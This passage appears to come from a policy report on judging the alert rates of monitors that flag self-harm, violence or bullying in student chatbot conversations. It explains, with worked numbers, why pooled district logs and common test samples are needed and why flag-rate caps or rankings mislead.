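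A single district's log contains too few alerts to estimate a detector's precision closely. If a district gets 40 alerts a year and finds that 13 are real, the detector's precision there could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 48%. Fifty such districts using the same categories would have 2,000 alerts, which would narrow the margin of error to about two percentage points. A state education department could supply the form and publish the combined results. Alert logs don't include missed incidents, so districts should also record incidents they discover in other ways.

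### Acting on an undisclosed rate

An unexplained flag rate is enough reason to ask questions. If a vendor announces that 1 in 50 student conversations shows signs of self-harm, violence or bullying, a regulator can reasonably open an inquiry, request the eight items above and ask the vendor to preserve its records. The harm would be serious if the figure were right, and little would be lost by inquiring if it were wrong. If the vendor refuses to answer, that doesn't show the flags are false, but it may justify using formal powers where they exist. Individual emergencies need a response whatever the overall rate is.

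The same figure can't support a numerical limit. Suppose a regulator allowed schools to use only chatbots with a flag rate below 1%. A vendor whose software flagged 2% could meet the limit by raising its threshold, without making any student safer. Schools would also have a reason to prefer monitors that miss more incidents.

Ranking products by flag rate is also misleading. Suppose two monitors are used in separate groups of schools, and 1.1% of prompts in each group are incidents. The first monitor flags 2% of prompts and half of its flags are correct, so it catches about 91% of incidents. The second flags 0.5% and 80% of its flags are correct, so it catches about 36%. The second group of schools would look four times as safe, even though incidents are equally common in both groups and the second monitor misses most of them.

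Even numbers that sound better can't support a reliable ranking if the companies measured them differently. In the DSA reports, Facebook reported the highest accuracy of the eight platforms and Snapchat the lowest, yet Snapchat reported catching 95% of violations and Facebook 52%. A regulator that wants to rank detectors should run them on the same sample of text, with the same reviewers deciding what counts as an incident.
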